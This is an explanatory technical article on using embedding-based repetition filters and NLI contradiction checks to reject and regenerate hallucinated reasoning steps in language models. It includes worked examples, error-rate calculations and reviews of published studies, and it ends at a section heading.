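# Repetition filters and contradiction checks against hallucinated reasoning steps in language models

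## Reasoning steps, hallucination and the two kinds of filter

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer a hard question. This reasoning can contain hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. They are hard to notice because a false sentence usually reads as smoothly as a true one. One remedy is to check each reasoning step while the model is still writing. A repetition filter rejects a step that is too similar to an earlier one, and a contradiction check rejects a step that conflicts with what came before. After a rejection, the model writes the step again. Both filters only compare pieces of text with each other and don't look anything up, which explains most of their strengths and weaknesses.

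### How a model writes a chain

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce a token, the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and draws one. It then repeats the process with the new token added to the text. The probability of a whole output is therefore the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on.

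A chain is the sequence of steps a model writes on the way to an answer. A step is one unit of that reasoning, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, though the exact division is a matter of convention. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts every sentence as a step, and its chains average between 18 and 32 steps depending on the model. For a shorter example, suppose a model is asked how many books remain in a library that has three shelves of 12 books each after readers borrow 8. A sound chain could be "Three shelves of 12 books make 36 books", then "Taking away 8 leaves 28".

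When the model writes the second of those sentences, it can use the number 36 because the number is already in the text. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that only the tokens persist from one computation to the next, and that they alone determine what the next computation can do. If the first sentence had ended in 38, the model would have continued from 38. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats the model's inability to delete an early mistake as the main structural weakness of ordinary generation, because every later token depends on a text that contains the mistake. A model can still write "wait, that is wrong" later, but the wrong sentence stays in its input.

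*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) turns the worry into a small formula. Let q̄ be the chance that a step fails when everything before it is correct, and let c measure how heavily earlier failures weigh on the present step. Suppose the chance of failure at step t equals q̄ plus c times the sum of the chances at all earlier steps. Then each step's chance is (1 + c) times that of the step before it, which gives

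qₜ ≈ q̄ (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With illustrative values of 2% for q̄ and 0.1 for c, the chance of failure is 2% at the first step, 4.7% at the tenth and 12.2% at the twentieth. The formula is a rough approximation. Neither parameter has been fitted to data, and the formula assumes that earlier errors always have equal weight.

An error in one reasoning step doesn't always carry through to the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning chains that led to correct answers, altered one step, removed everything after it and made the model continue. Sometimes the model ignored the altered step, sometimes it noticed and corrected it, and sometimes it followed it to a wrong answer. The difficulty of the task for the model mattered most. When numbers were altered, Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school word problems and in 64.5% on a harder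 set of multistep arithmetic problems. Each step is input to the next, but the damage a bad step does varies greatly. It seems to be greatest on the problems where a model most needs its written reasoning.

### Hallucinated steps and three separate faults

A hallucinated step is a step that is false, or that neither the problem, the accepted steps nor common knowledge supports. An accepted step is one that has passed the filters and stays in the text the model continues from. Suppose the library chain has so far only the accepted step "Three shelves of 12 books make 36 books". The next step could go wrong in any of these ways:

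- Repetition: "So the library has 36 books in total."
- Contradiction: "The library has 30 books on its shelves before anyone borrows."
- Unsupported or false content: "Two of the borrowed books came back that afternoon", which the problem never mentions, or "Taking 8 from 36 leaves 26", which is bad arithmetic.

A repeated reasoning step is as true as the step it repeats, but it adds text without getting any closer to the answer. Calling it a hallucination uses the word broadly, to mean any faulty output. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists repetition, contradiction between steps and hallucination as separate types of error. A repetition filter may still help against hallucination indirectly, if repetition makes a model more likely to go wrong later, but that needs its own evidence.

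Even in the narrow sense, researchers have not used "hallucination" consistently. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how the term's meaning has changed. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization, it covers anything the source document does not support, whether or not it is true. Present-day use applies it to claims that are false about the world. In their example, a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in factual question answering might not. Liu and colleagues conclude that a claim can be judged false only relative to a stated reference, with a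 rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

They also distinguish false claims from unknown ones, and call only the false ones hallucinations. They would class the claim about returned library books as unknown. Lu and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any step that introduces "incorrect or unsupported information". The broader definition seems better for reasoning chains, since an invented premise can ruin an answer as much as a false one. In the library example, subtracting 8 and then adding back the 2 invented returns gives the wrong answer, 30.

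If accepted steps count as support, a filter can accept a false step because it follows from an earlier error. Suppose the first step wrongly said 38 and the filter accepted it. "38 minus 8 is 30" is then correct arithmetic based on an accepted step, but "30 books remain" is still false. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes this ambiguity between a step's local correctness and its contribution to the whole, and avoids it by keeping each chain only up to its first incorrect step. A filter working in the middle of a chain can't do this, because the location of the first incorrect step is unknown.

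A false step does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to locate the hallucinated step in wrong solutions by two small Qwen models. When the step was factually false, they turned it into a separate question for the original model. They counted another wrong answer as a gap in knowledge, and concluded from a correct one that the surrounding reasoning had misled the model. Misleading reasoning accounted for nearly 70% of the hallucinations, and the rest were conflicts with the context or gaps in knowledge. The figure depends on the stronger model's judgement, and a question may be easier to answer on its own. If the figure is roughly right, it matters for any method that asks for a second attempt, because the text that misled the model is still in the context.

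### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The repetition filter uses embeddings to detect when a step repeats an earlier one, even in different words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so a program can compare texts by calculation. A neural network called an encoder produces the embedding, having been trained to give similar numbers to texts with related meanings. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (Karbasi, 2026) describes the result as a space in which related words occupy nearby regions. Sentence encoders extend this idea to whole sentences.

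Each list defines an arrow from the origin of that space, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To compute it, multiply the lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two are enough to show the arithmetic, with invented values:

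| Step | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the first step |
|---|---|---|
| "Three shelves of 12 books make 36 books" | (3, 4) | 1 |
| "So the library has 36 books in total" | (4, 3) | (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96 |
| "Taking away 8 leaves 28" | (4, −3) | (3×4 − 4×3) / (5×5) = 0 |

A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The score depends only on direction, so (6, 8) would score the same as (3, 4). A repetition filter rejects a new step if its similarity to any accepted step is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would reject the second sentence in the table and keep the third.

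The method is appealing because it can match sentences that have few words in common, like the two about 36 books. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) makes the same point with "The weather is cold today" and "It is freezing today", which share only "is" and "today". The example's made-up three-number embeddings, (0.80, 0.50, 0.30) and (0.75, 0.55, 0.35), have a cosine similarity of about 0.996.

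The score measures how close two steps are in the encoder's space, which is not quite the same as whether they mean the same thing. The steps of one chain are all about the same books and shelves, so even a useful new step will probably score well above 0 against the earlier ones. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) shows that a negated sentence can score very close to the original, so detecting conflicts between steps requires a different tool.

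### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. There are three possible labels, which *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) defines by the possible worlds in which the two texts are true. The examples below come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to the people who wrote the sentence pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

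| Label | Meaning | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Every world that makes the premise true makes the hypothesis true | "There are animals outdoors." |
| Neutral | The premise leaves the hypothesis open | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." |
| Contradiction | No world makes both true | "The pets are sitting on a couch." |

An NLI classifier learns to assign these labels from many such pairs; Bowman and colleagues collected about 570,000. It outputs a probability for each label. In a contradiction check, the premise is the problem or an accepted step, and the hypothesis is the new step. The check rejects the new step if the probability of contradiction is above a threshold. It doesn't reject neutral steps, because a step that adds something new is often neutral towards any single earlier step. The claim about the two returned library books is also neutral, so the check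 fails to catch it.

The training data are looser than the strict definitions in the table. Bowman and colleagues asked people for captions that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. They then collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs, and all five agreed on only 58% of the pairs. A classifier trained on such pairs learns what people tend to call a contradiction. Other datasets create contradictions by editing true sentences. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, swap a name, change a number or turn an adjective into its opposite. Many faulty reasoning steps also contain a changed number.

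People judging whether two texts contradict each other also have to assume that both describe the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two reports of a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same boat. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows that classifiers make this assumption even for texts where it does not hold. In one of its examples, a sentence says that "he" made his debut as a director in 2009, and the claim paired with it says that Sabbir Khan made his in 2001. The classifier reports a contradiction, although nothing indicates that "he" is Khan. Reasoning chains are full of pronouns, and also of suppositions, which can conflict without either being a mistake. A proof by cases may need both "Suppose n is even" and, four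 lines later, "Suppose n is odd", although the two cannot both hold.

### What a contradiction proves

If the classifier is right that two steps contradict each other, at least one of them is false. This inference is the whole logical basis of the contradiction check, and it is valid but limited.

A contradiction check does not identify which of two conflicting steps is false. *Contradiction* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates two relations that natural language inference (NLI) labels as contradiction. "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" are contradictories, so one must be true and the other false. "The dog is black all over" and "The dog is white all over" are contraries, which cannot both be true but are both false if the dog is brown. Numerical steps that disagree are nearly always contraries. If one step gives the library's stock as 38 books and a later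 one gives it as 30, both may be wrong.

Contradiction is also symmetric, so if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. Yet *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models changed their verdict on about one in ten contradictory pairs when the two sentences were swapped. The contradiction check treats the two sides differently by design, always rejecting the newer step. This is reasonable when a step conflicts with the problem statement, because the problem is true by stipulation and the step must be wrong. When a step conflicts with an earlier accepted step, the check relies on the older one being right. If the older step is false, the check keeps it and rejects the step that would have corrected it.

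Agreement between steps proves even less, because consistent steps can all be false. "Three shelves of 12 books make 38 books" is consistent with "Taking away 8 leaves 30", but both are false of this library. Entailment does not show that a step is true either, because a false premise can entail a false conclusion. Comparing steps two at a time can also miss a conflict among three. Any two of "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Cara" and "Cara is taller than Anna" can be true together, but all three cannot.

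### Checking a step before it is kept

Most older methods for repairing a model's output have the model criticize and revise a complete draft. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) contrasts this with intervening while the model is still writing, and objects that revising whole drafts adds computation and delay. In a reasoning chain, the timing also affects what the model reads. A critic of a finished answer finds an error only after the model has built on it. A filter that rejects a step before it is kept removes that step from the input, so later steps never depend on it and the model has one sentence to rewrite instead of a page. However, the filter has access only to the problem and the steps so far, so it can't distinguish a restatement that sets up the next calculation from idle repetition. A reader of the finished chain can tell which it was, and can often test the final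 answer directly, for instance by substituting it back into the problem.

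## The filter-and-regenerate loop, with a worked example

To use the two filters, a designer must decide which texts to compare, when to reject a step, and what to do if the model keeps failing. Uscidda, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *LATTS*, describe a general loop for this that works with any verifier, meaning any model or program that scores a step. With the two filters as the verifier, the loop runs as follows:

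1. Sample a candidate for the next step, given the problem and the accepted steps.
2. Compute the candidate's embedding and find its highest cosine similarity to any accepted step.
3. Run the NLI classifier on the candidate against the problem and against each accepted step, and find the highest probability of contradiction.
4. Reject the candidate if either score is above its threshold. Otherwise accept it and go back to 1, until the chain reaches an answer.
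5. After a rejection, delete the candidate and sample again from the same text, up to K times.
6. If every candidate fails, apply a fallback: keep the best one, stop, or delete some accepted steps and continue from further back.

The loop deletes rejected candidates, so each attempt at a step starts from exactly the same text. Uscidda and colleagues show that, with a fixed threshold and unlimited attempts, the accepted steps therefore follow the model's own probabilities, restricted to the steps that pass. The loop only selects among steps the model could already have written. If the model has almost no chance of writing a correct version, resampling will rarely produce one.

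### A six-step chain

Suppose the problem is: "A bakery bakes 5 trays of 24 rolls. It sells 70 rolls in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. It packs the remaining rolls in bags of 5 and sells each bag for $4. How much do the bags bring in?" The bakery starts with 120 rolls and has 50 left after the morning and 25 after the afternoon. Those fill 5 bags, so the correct answer is $20.

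The table follows a model through this problem with thresholds of 0.90 for cosine similarity and 0.80 for contradiction. The steps and scores are invented to illustrate the procedure.

| Step | Candidate | Highest cosine similarity | Highest contradiction probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Five trays of 24 rolls make 120 rolls." | none yet | 0.02 | Accept |
| 2 | "So the bakery has 120 rolls in all." | 0.95 | 0.02 | Reject: repetition |
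| 2, second attempt | "Selling 70 in the morning leaves 50." | 0.71 | 0.04 | Accept |
| 3 | "Half of 50 is 20, so the bakery sells 20 in the afternoon." | 0.78 | 0.15 | Accept, though false |
| 4 | "The bakery sold 60 rolls in the morning, so 40 are left." | 0.82 | 0.96 | Reject: contradiction |
| 4, second attempt | "Taking 20 from 50 leaves 30 rolls." | 0.80 | 0.05 | Accept |
| 5 | "Thirty rolls fill 6 bags of 5." | 0.69 | 0.06 | Accept |
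| 6 | "Six bags at $4 each bring in $24." | 0.62 | 0.03 | Accept |

The filters removed two bad steps, but the answer is still wrong. "Half of 50 is 20" is new, so the repetition filter accepts it. It also doesn't contradict any single earlier sentence, since neither the problem nor the accepted steps give the value of half of 50. Every later step is correct arithmetic based on that mistake.

The false step can also block its own correction. If the model had written "Half of 50 is 25, so 25 rolls are left" at step 4, the check would probably have rejected it for conflicting with step 3.

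### How far the error rate falls

To calculate what the loop can achieve, let p be the chance that a candidate is hallucinated, d the share of hallucinated candidates that the filters reject, and f the share of sound candidates that they reject. For simplicity, assume every candidate is either hallucinated or both sound and useful. This leaves out sound candidates that only repeat earlier steps.

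Out of all candidates, a share p(1 − d) are hallucinated and pass, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) are sound and pass. If the loop samples until something passes, the error rate among accepted steps is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The denominator is the chance that a candidate passes. The expected number of draws per step is 1 divided by that chance. Uscidda and colleagues also prove this for their loop.

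This example again uses illustrative values: p = 0.2, d = 0.5 and f = 0.1. Hallucinated steps that pass make up 0.10 of all candidates and sound steps that pass make up 0.72, so the loop accepts 0.82 of all candidates. The error rate falls from 20% to 0.10/0.82, or 12.2%, and the loop needs an average of 1.22 draws per step. If steps fail independently, the chance that a ten-step chain contains no error rises from 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, to 0.878¹⁰, or 27.2%.

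The formula means that filtering multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 0.56 here. Filtering therefore helps only if it rejects a larger share of false steps than of sound ones. When p is 0.95, the odds of error are 19 to 1, and filtering reduces them to about 10.6 to 1. The error rate is still 91%, so regeneration helps little when the model is almost always wrong.

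K does not appear in the formula, so allowing more attempts makes the fallback rarer but does not make an accepted step more likely to be true. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same point about computer programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. They found that wrong programs that pass limit accuracy, however much computing is used. They used the tests from a standard programming benchmark as the filter and a much more thorough set to check which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the filter, those from weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

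### When the model repeats its mistake

The calculation assumes that p is the same at every step. In practice some steps are much harder than others, and a rejection is evidence that the current step is a hard one. Suppose the average error rate is still 20%, but nearly all the errors come from one step in five:

| Kind of step | Share of steps | Error rate before filtering | Error rate after filtering |
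|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 1.25% | 0.7% |
| Hard | 20% | 95% | 91.3% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 18.8% |

With the same filters as before, the overall error rate now falls by about one percentage point instead of eight. The share of accepted steps that are false rises from 12% for those that pass on the first attempt to 85% for those that pass on the fourth, because a step that needs four attempts is almost certainly a hard one.

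Some evidence suggests that models do fail in this uneven way. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took factual questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 solutions per mathematics problem and found many problems that the model solved only rarely. Both studies tested whole answers, so they don't show how strongly attempts at a single reasoning step are correlated.

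The most direct evidence about single steps is more encouraging. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled alternative next steps from one partly written solution and had the model finish the solution 16 times from each of the 27 usable alternatives. The median alternative led to a correct answer about 94% of the time, and only two did so in half of the runs or fewer. At a point like this, a second attempt will probably replace a bad step with a good one, but resampling helps much less when the model makes the same mistake consistently.

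Stroebl and colleagues found that this limits how many attempts are worth making. They assigned a reward to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong one that passed the tests. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10, because problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a wrong program is more likely to pass. If the penalty is larger than the reward, the best number can be zero.

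The filters' mistakes are also correlated. If the model usually writes "half of 50 is 20" at step 3 and the contradiction check doesn't detect bad arithmetic, d is close to zero at that step, whatever its average. The ten-step figure also treats each step's chance of error as independent of earlier steps, although an accepted error can lead to more errors later.

Having another model write the new attempt may help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They used this difference to detect errors and did not test regeneration, but the result suggests that a second model would often avoid errors that the first one repeats.

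### False alarms and the number of comparisons

The contradiction check compares a new step with every accepted step, so it has more chances to raise a false alarm as the chain grows. If each comparison wrongly reports a contradiction 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting a sound step after n accepted steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance is about 10% after 10 steps and 26% after 30.

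False alarms that are equally common on sound and false steps don't change the error rate, because they shrink 1 − d and 1 − f by the same factor. But they do increase the number of attempts. After 30 steps, a loop that would otherwise accept 82% of candidates accepts only 61%, and needs 1.65 draws per step instead of 1.22.

A false alarm does more harm when a step's content triggers it. In the bakery chain, a classifier that treats "leaves 50" and "leaves 30 rolls" as describing the same time of day will report a contradiction, and will probably report it again for every rewording. The loop then keeps rejecting this necessary step until it reaches the fallback.

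In *Re3*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem with a system that writes stories of more than 2,000 words. They warn that comparing all pairs of statements can produce "a sea of false positive" contradictions. In a test with 200 pairs of character descriptions and stories, half of them contradictory, they compared every sentence of the description with every sentence of the story and took the highest contradiction probability. The contradiction check in the loop also uses the highest probability.

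They scored the result by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen contradictory pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing gives 0.5, and this method reached 0.528. Comparing each story sentence only with the most relevant sentence of the description raised the score to 0.610. A more elaborate system, which extracted facts such as a character's age or occupation and compared only those, reached 0.684. Stories differ from mathematical reasoning, and classifiers have changed since 2022, so the exact scores may not apply here. The results are still evidence against taking the maximum over many comparisons without first choosing which ones matter.

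The number of comparisons also determines much of the compute required. If the problem counts as one text, each candidate for step t needs t runs of the NLI classifier: one against the problem and t − 1 against the accepted steps. A chain of n steps therefore needs n(n + 1)/2 runs if every candidate passes, which is 21 for six steps and 465 for 30. At 1.22 draws per step, the 30-step chain needs about 567. The bakery chain needs 27 because of its two rejections, or 25 if the program checks for repetition first and skips the classifier for repeats. The repetition filter takes less compute because it needs only one new embedding per candidate and can store the earlier ones.

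For comparison, Uscidda and colleagues used a verifier that reads the whole chain at once, so each candidate needed only one call. Their loop made about 20 calls per problem on 500 competition mathematics problems. However, each call ran a model with 7 billion parameters, and an NLI classifier is usually much smaller. A program can also run many comparisons in parallel.

### When every attempt fails

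A limit on attempts forces the designer to choose a fallback. Uscidda and colleagues compared four, using a small Llama model that had up to 32 attempts at each step and a verifier with a very strict threshold:

- Stop and give a default answer such as "I don't know".
- Keep the rejected candidate with the highest score.
- Delete the previous accepted step and try that one again.
- Delete the whole chain and start over.

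Deleting the previous step gave the best balance of accuracy and computation. It was more accurate than starting over and used less computation. Stopping or keeping the best candidate used less computation but gave lower accuracy.

A contradiction check can reject a correct step because an earlier accepted step is false, which is an extra reason to go back. In the bakery example, a model that kept proposing 25 remaining rolls at step 4 would fail every time, while deleting step 3 would give it another chance to halve 50 correctly. If the false step is several steps back, deleting only the latest one isn't enough. The classifier's scores show which accepted step conflicts with the new one, so a program could return to that point directly, although the older step may be the true one.

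Keeping the best candidate is harder with two filters than with one verifier. A cosine similarity of 0.93 and a contradiction probability of 0.85 are on different scales, so the designer needs a rule for which failure is worse. A repeated true step is usually the safer choice, since it adds nothing false. But if the model keeps repeating itself, the loop may make no progress, so it also needs a limit on the total number of steps.

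Xiong and colleagues set two limits on regeneration. Their program makes at most eight attempts at a step and then keeps the highest-scoring one. After 12 rejections in the same problem, it accepts every later step. These limits bound the amount of computation, but the second leaves the rest of a difficult chain unfiltered.

### Loops that researchers have run

No published study appears to have tested a repetition filter, a contradiction check and regeneration together on reasoning steps. The calculations above therefore describe what the combination would do under the stated assumptions, and the evidence for it comes from systems that use some of its parts.

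The story-writing system *Re3* comes closest to using both filters. It discards passages that show signs of repetition, such as copying parts of the prompt, and ranks the rest by coherence and relevance. It then uses an entailment classifier to find contradictions between new and old facts about the characters. When it finds one, it edits the passage instead of generating a new one. When Yang and colleagues removed the module that finds and edits contradictions, human readers judged 60.3% of the stories coherent, compared with 57.3% with the module, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their experiments removed whole modules at a time, so they don't isolate the effect of the repetition rule.

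Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a repetition filter with regeneration in a large project, *Abstraction-of-Thought Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write solutions for training other models, in which each step began with its general purpose, followed by the details. For solutions in ordinary language, their program checked that the final answer was correct and that no two steps overlapped too much in wording. The number of words two steps shared, divided by the number of different words in both together, had to be below 0.5. If a solution failed, the model rewrote all of it, up to 10 times. The program kept the first version that passed and discarded the question if none did.

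Hong and colleagues started with 400,000 questions and kept about 348,000 solutions. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged 96 valid. This shows that a loop of this kind can run at scale and produce mostly good text, but it says very little about the repetition filter:

- The prompt already contained the correct answer, and every solution had to reach it.
- About half of the solutions were computer programs, which had to produce the correct answer but did not go through the overlap test.
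- There was no comparison with a version of the pipeline that lacked the overlap test.

Word overlap also misses many reworded repeats that embeddings would catch, though cosine thresholds have their own failures. "Five trays of 24 rolls make 120 rolls" and "So the bakery has 120 rolls in all" share only "120" and "rolls" out of 13 different words, an overlap of 0.15, so the second sentence would easily pass the filter.

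Sane and McLean (2024), in *A NotSo Simple Way to Beat Simple Bench*, tested a loop that gives the model a reason for each rejection. The loop prompts a language model to check whether the latest step agrees with the earlier steps, the problem and the laws of nature. If the check finds a fault, the model revises the step using that feedback. This could help with mistakes the model would repeat if it simply tried again, because the feedback changes the text it starts from. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored about as well with the loop as the next generation of models did without it. But each result came from only 50 trials. The system also restarted chains and compared several of them, so the contribution of the step check is unknown.

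The best evidence that rejecting and resampling steps can work comes from Xiong and colleagues. They trained a small add-on to predict which of a language model's steps would lead to failure, and left the model itself unchanged. On five sets of competition mathematics problems, the loop raised the average accuracy of three models by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points. The models generated 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens as in a single pass.

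They also tested a version that rejected steps at random. Average accuracy stayed at 54.5% for Qwen3-14B, fell from 25.1% to 20.9% for a Llama model, and rose from 56.7% to 60.3% for gpt-oss-20b. Resampling alone gave no consistent benefit, so most of the gain must come from choosing the right steps to reject. The loop from *LATTS*, which relies on a separate verifier, did little better in the same experiments. It gained 1.7 points with Qwen3-14B and lost slightly with the other two models. Uscidda and colleagues had reported large gains, but they used much smaller models to write the steps, which may have made the verifier's judgements more useful.

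The positive result is hard to apply to the filters for two reasons. The trained add-on learned from whether solutions eventually succeeded, while embeddings and NLI classifiers measure only similarity and conflict. Its steps were also up to 2,048 tokens long, far longer than a sentence. When Xiong and colleagues varied the maximum step length with Qwen3-14B, accuracy was similar between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens but lower with shorter steps. A loop that judges every sentence makes many more decisions per solution, and any of them could reject something the solution needs.

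## Deduction search that discards duplicate and unsupported steps

In 2022, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built programs that prove a statement one short step at a time. The programs discard a step if it duplicates an earlier one or isn't supported by the premises it came from. Unlike the two-filter loop, they count only exact duplicates as repeats, check for support instead of contradiction, and end one branch of the search after a rejection instead of forcing a rewrite.

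### Combining statements two at a time

Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, built a program called SCSearch. Its input is a goal sentence and up to 25 premises, some of which may be irrelevant. A step model, which is a small language model with 3 billion parameters, reads two statements and writes a conclusion. The search runs as follows:

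1. List every pair of premises, and score each pair with another model that predicts whether it will help to prove the goal.
2. Take the highest-scoring pair and sample a conclusion from the step model.
3. Discard the conclusion if it is identical to an earlier one.
4. Otherwise, run an NLI classifier on the conclusion and the goal. Stop if the probability that the conclusion entails the goal is above 0.81.
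5. If not, pair the conclusion with every premise and every earlier conclusion, add these pairs to the list, and go back to 2. Give up after 20 steps.

The step model never sees the goal, so it can't skip straight to the goal. Bostrom and colleagues compared SCSearch with a model that saw the goal and wrote the whole proof at once. They used EntailmentBank, a set of expert-written proofs about elementary science, and judged 100 steps from each system by hand. About 82% of SCSearch's steps followed from their premises, compared with 65% of the other model's. If errors are equally likely at every step, about 58% of SCSearch's proofs contain no error, compared with 35% of the other model's. However, SCSearch reached only 53% of the true goals when the premises included irrelevant ones.

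Many of the remaining errors came from combining premises that don't belong together. Given "Earthquake can change the earth's surface" and "In a short amount of time is similar to rapidly", the step model generated "Earthquake changes the earth's surface rapidly." SCSearch keeps this sentence because it is not an exact duplicate, and a contradiction check would probably keep it too, since it contradicts neither premise.

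Errors also compounded, as when the model derived "Parents will inherit a scar on both knees" from the garbled statement "Offspring will inherit a scar on both knees except not both knees" and another statement about inheriting a scar from parents. The garbled statement contradicts itself, which a check that only compares a new step with earlier ones isn't designed to detect.

When two premises don't fit, the step model tends to copy one of them. Bostrom and colleagues therefore had the search favour pairs for which the model was unlikely to copy the first premise. At least in this form, the tendency to copy was a poor sign of which premises belonged together. The search reached 20% of the goals when all premises were relevant and 0.9% when some were not, compared with 34% and 5% when it took the pairs in order.

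### Testing a step by running it backwards

Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, extended the search to proofs with a missing premise. They added an abductive model, which takes a conclusion and one premise and guesses the other premise. For example, from "A fox needs oxygen" and "A fox is an animal", it should guess "Animals need oxygen". The program works forward from the premises and backward from the goal. It samples up to 10 conclusions or 40 guesses at each step, then applies four validators:

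- De-duplication removes any output that is identical to an earlier one or copies an input.
- The consanguinity limit stops the program from combining statements that are too closely related. It can't pair a conclusion with a premise that produced it, so "A fox needs oxygen" can't go back together with "A fox is an animal". Looking further back in a statement's ancestry didn't help.
- Abductive agreement tests a conclusion. The program hides each premise in turn, and the abductive model guesses it from the conclusion and the other premise. Both guesses must be close to the originals.
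- Deductive agreement tests a guessed premise. The step model combines the guess with the known premise, and the result must be close to the original conclusion.

To measure closeness, the program combines two scores. One is ROUGE-1, written r here, which measures how many words two sentences share. The other is the probability e, from an NLI classifier, that one sentence entails the other. Their harmonic mean is

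E = 2re / (r + e)

E is low if either score is low. For example, E is 0.64 when r = 0.5 and e = 0.9. Sprague and colleagues counted a missing premise as recovered if E was at least 0.7. They don't give the thresholds for the two agreement tests.

These tests are stricter than a contradiction check, which accepts neutral steps. The score requires entailment, so a neutral result counts against the step. The earthquake conclusion would be less likely to pass, because the abductive model would have to recover the phrase "in a short amount of time" from a sentence that doesn't contain it.

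### More valid steps, fewer complete proofs

Sprague and colleagues tested the program with and without its validators on EntailmentBank and on *Everyday Norms: Why Not?*, a set of 100 proofs they wrote about whether everyday actions are appropriate. The last three rows below come from human judgements.

| Measure | Without validators | With validators |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises recovered, EntailmentBank | 39% | 14% |
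| Missing premises recovered, *Everyday Norms* | 13% | 2% |
| Valid steps among all those explored | 40% | 73% |
| Valid steps in the top-ranked proofs | 53% | 87% |
| Reported recoveries that were correct | 68% | 82% |

Among all the steps explored, the validators cut the odds that a step was invalid from about 1.5 to 0.4. This multiplies the odds by about 0.26, a larger reduction than the factor of 0.56 in the earlier worked example. The estimate is rough because each validity figure comes from only 50 steps and the two searches explored different steps.

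If the human judgements apply to all reported recoveries on EntailmentBank, adding validators cut the share of missing premises that the program truly recovered from about 27% to about 11%. Part of this drop probably comes from the validators rejecting sound and useful steps. Sprague and colleagues warn that heavy filtering can remove a precisely worded conclusion that the rest of the proof needs.

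They also compared the program with simpler systems. SCSearch, which can only reason forward, recovered none of the missing premises. A model trained to write the missing premise directly, without a proof, recovered 56% on EntailmentBank. It still recovered 32% when the researchers hid the goal, which should make the task logically impossible, so much of its success must have come from patterns in the dataset.

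The experiments are good evidence that filtering can make steps more valid. But they test the validators only as a group, so they don't show how much de-duplication contributed. The agreement tests probably account for most of the improvement, since an exact copy of a true premise is still true.

### Errors that the validators missed

The program still often built deeper proofs that restated the same information in slightly different words. Exact matching can't detect this kind of repetition, and the consanguinity limit didn't prevent it. But small rewordings sometimes helped the search, because the scoring models gave particular phrasings higher scores. A filter based on embeddings would have caught more of these repeats, including some useful ones.

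Some outputs repeated only part of a premise. One premise described a highly reflective substance that conducted electricity and had a high melting point, and the conclusion mentioned only the melting point. The abductive model then generated the hypothesis that the substance was reflective and conducted electricity. This added nothing to the premise, but it passed the validators.

The program could also derive apparently good steps from false statements. It produced "Grass and a cow are both living things" from "A plant is a kind of living thing" and "Grass and a cow are both a kind of plant." The output is true, but any proof that relies on this step is unsound because a cow is not a plant. The agreement tests measure how well a step fits its inputs, and Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't test whether those inputs are true.

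### Rejecting conclusions that are too far from their premises

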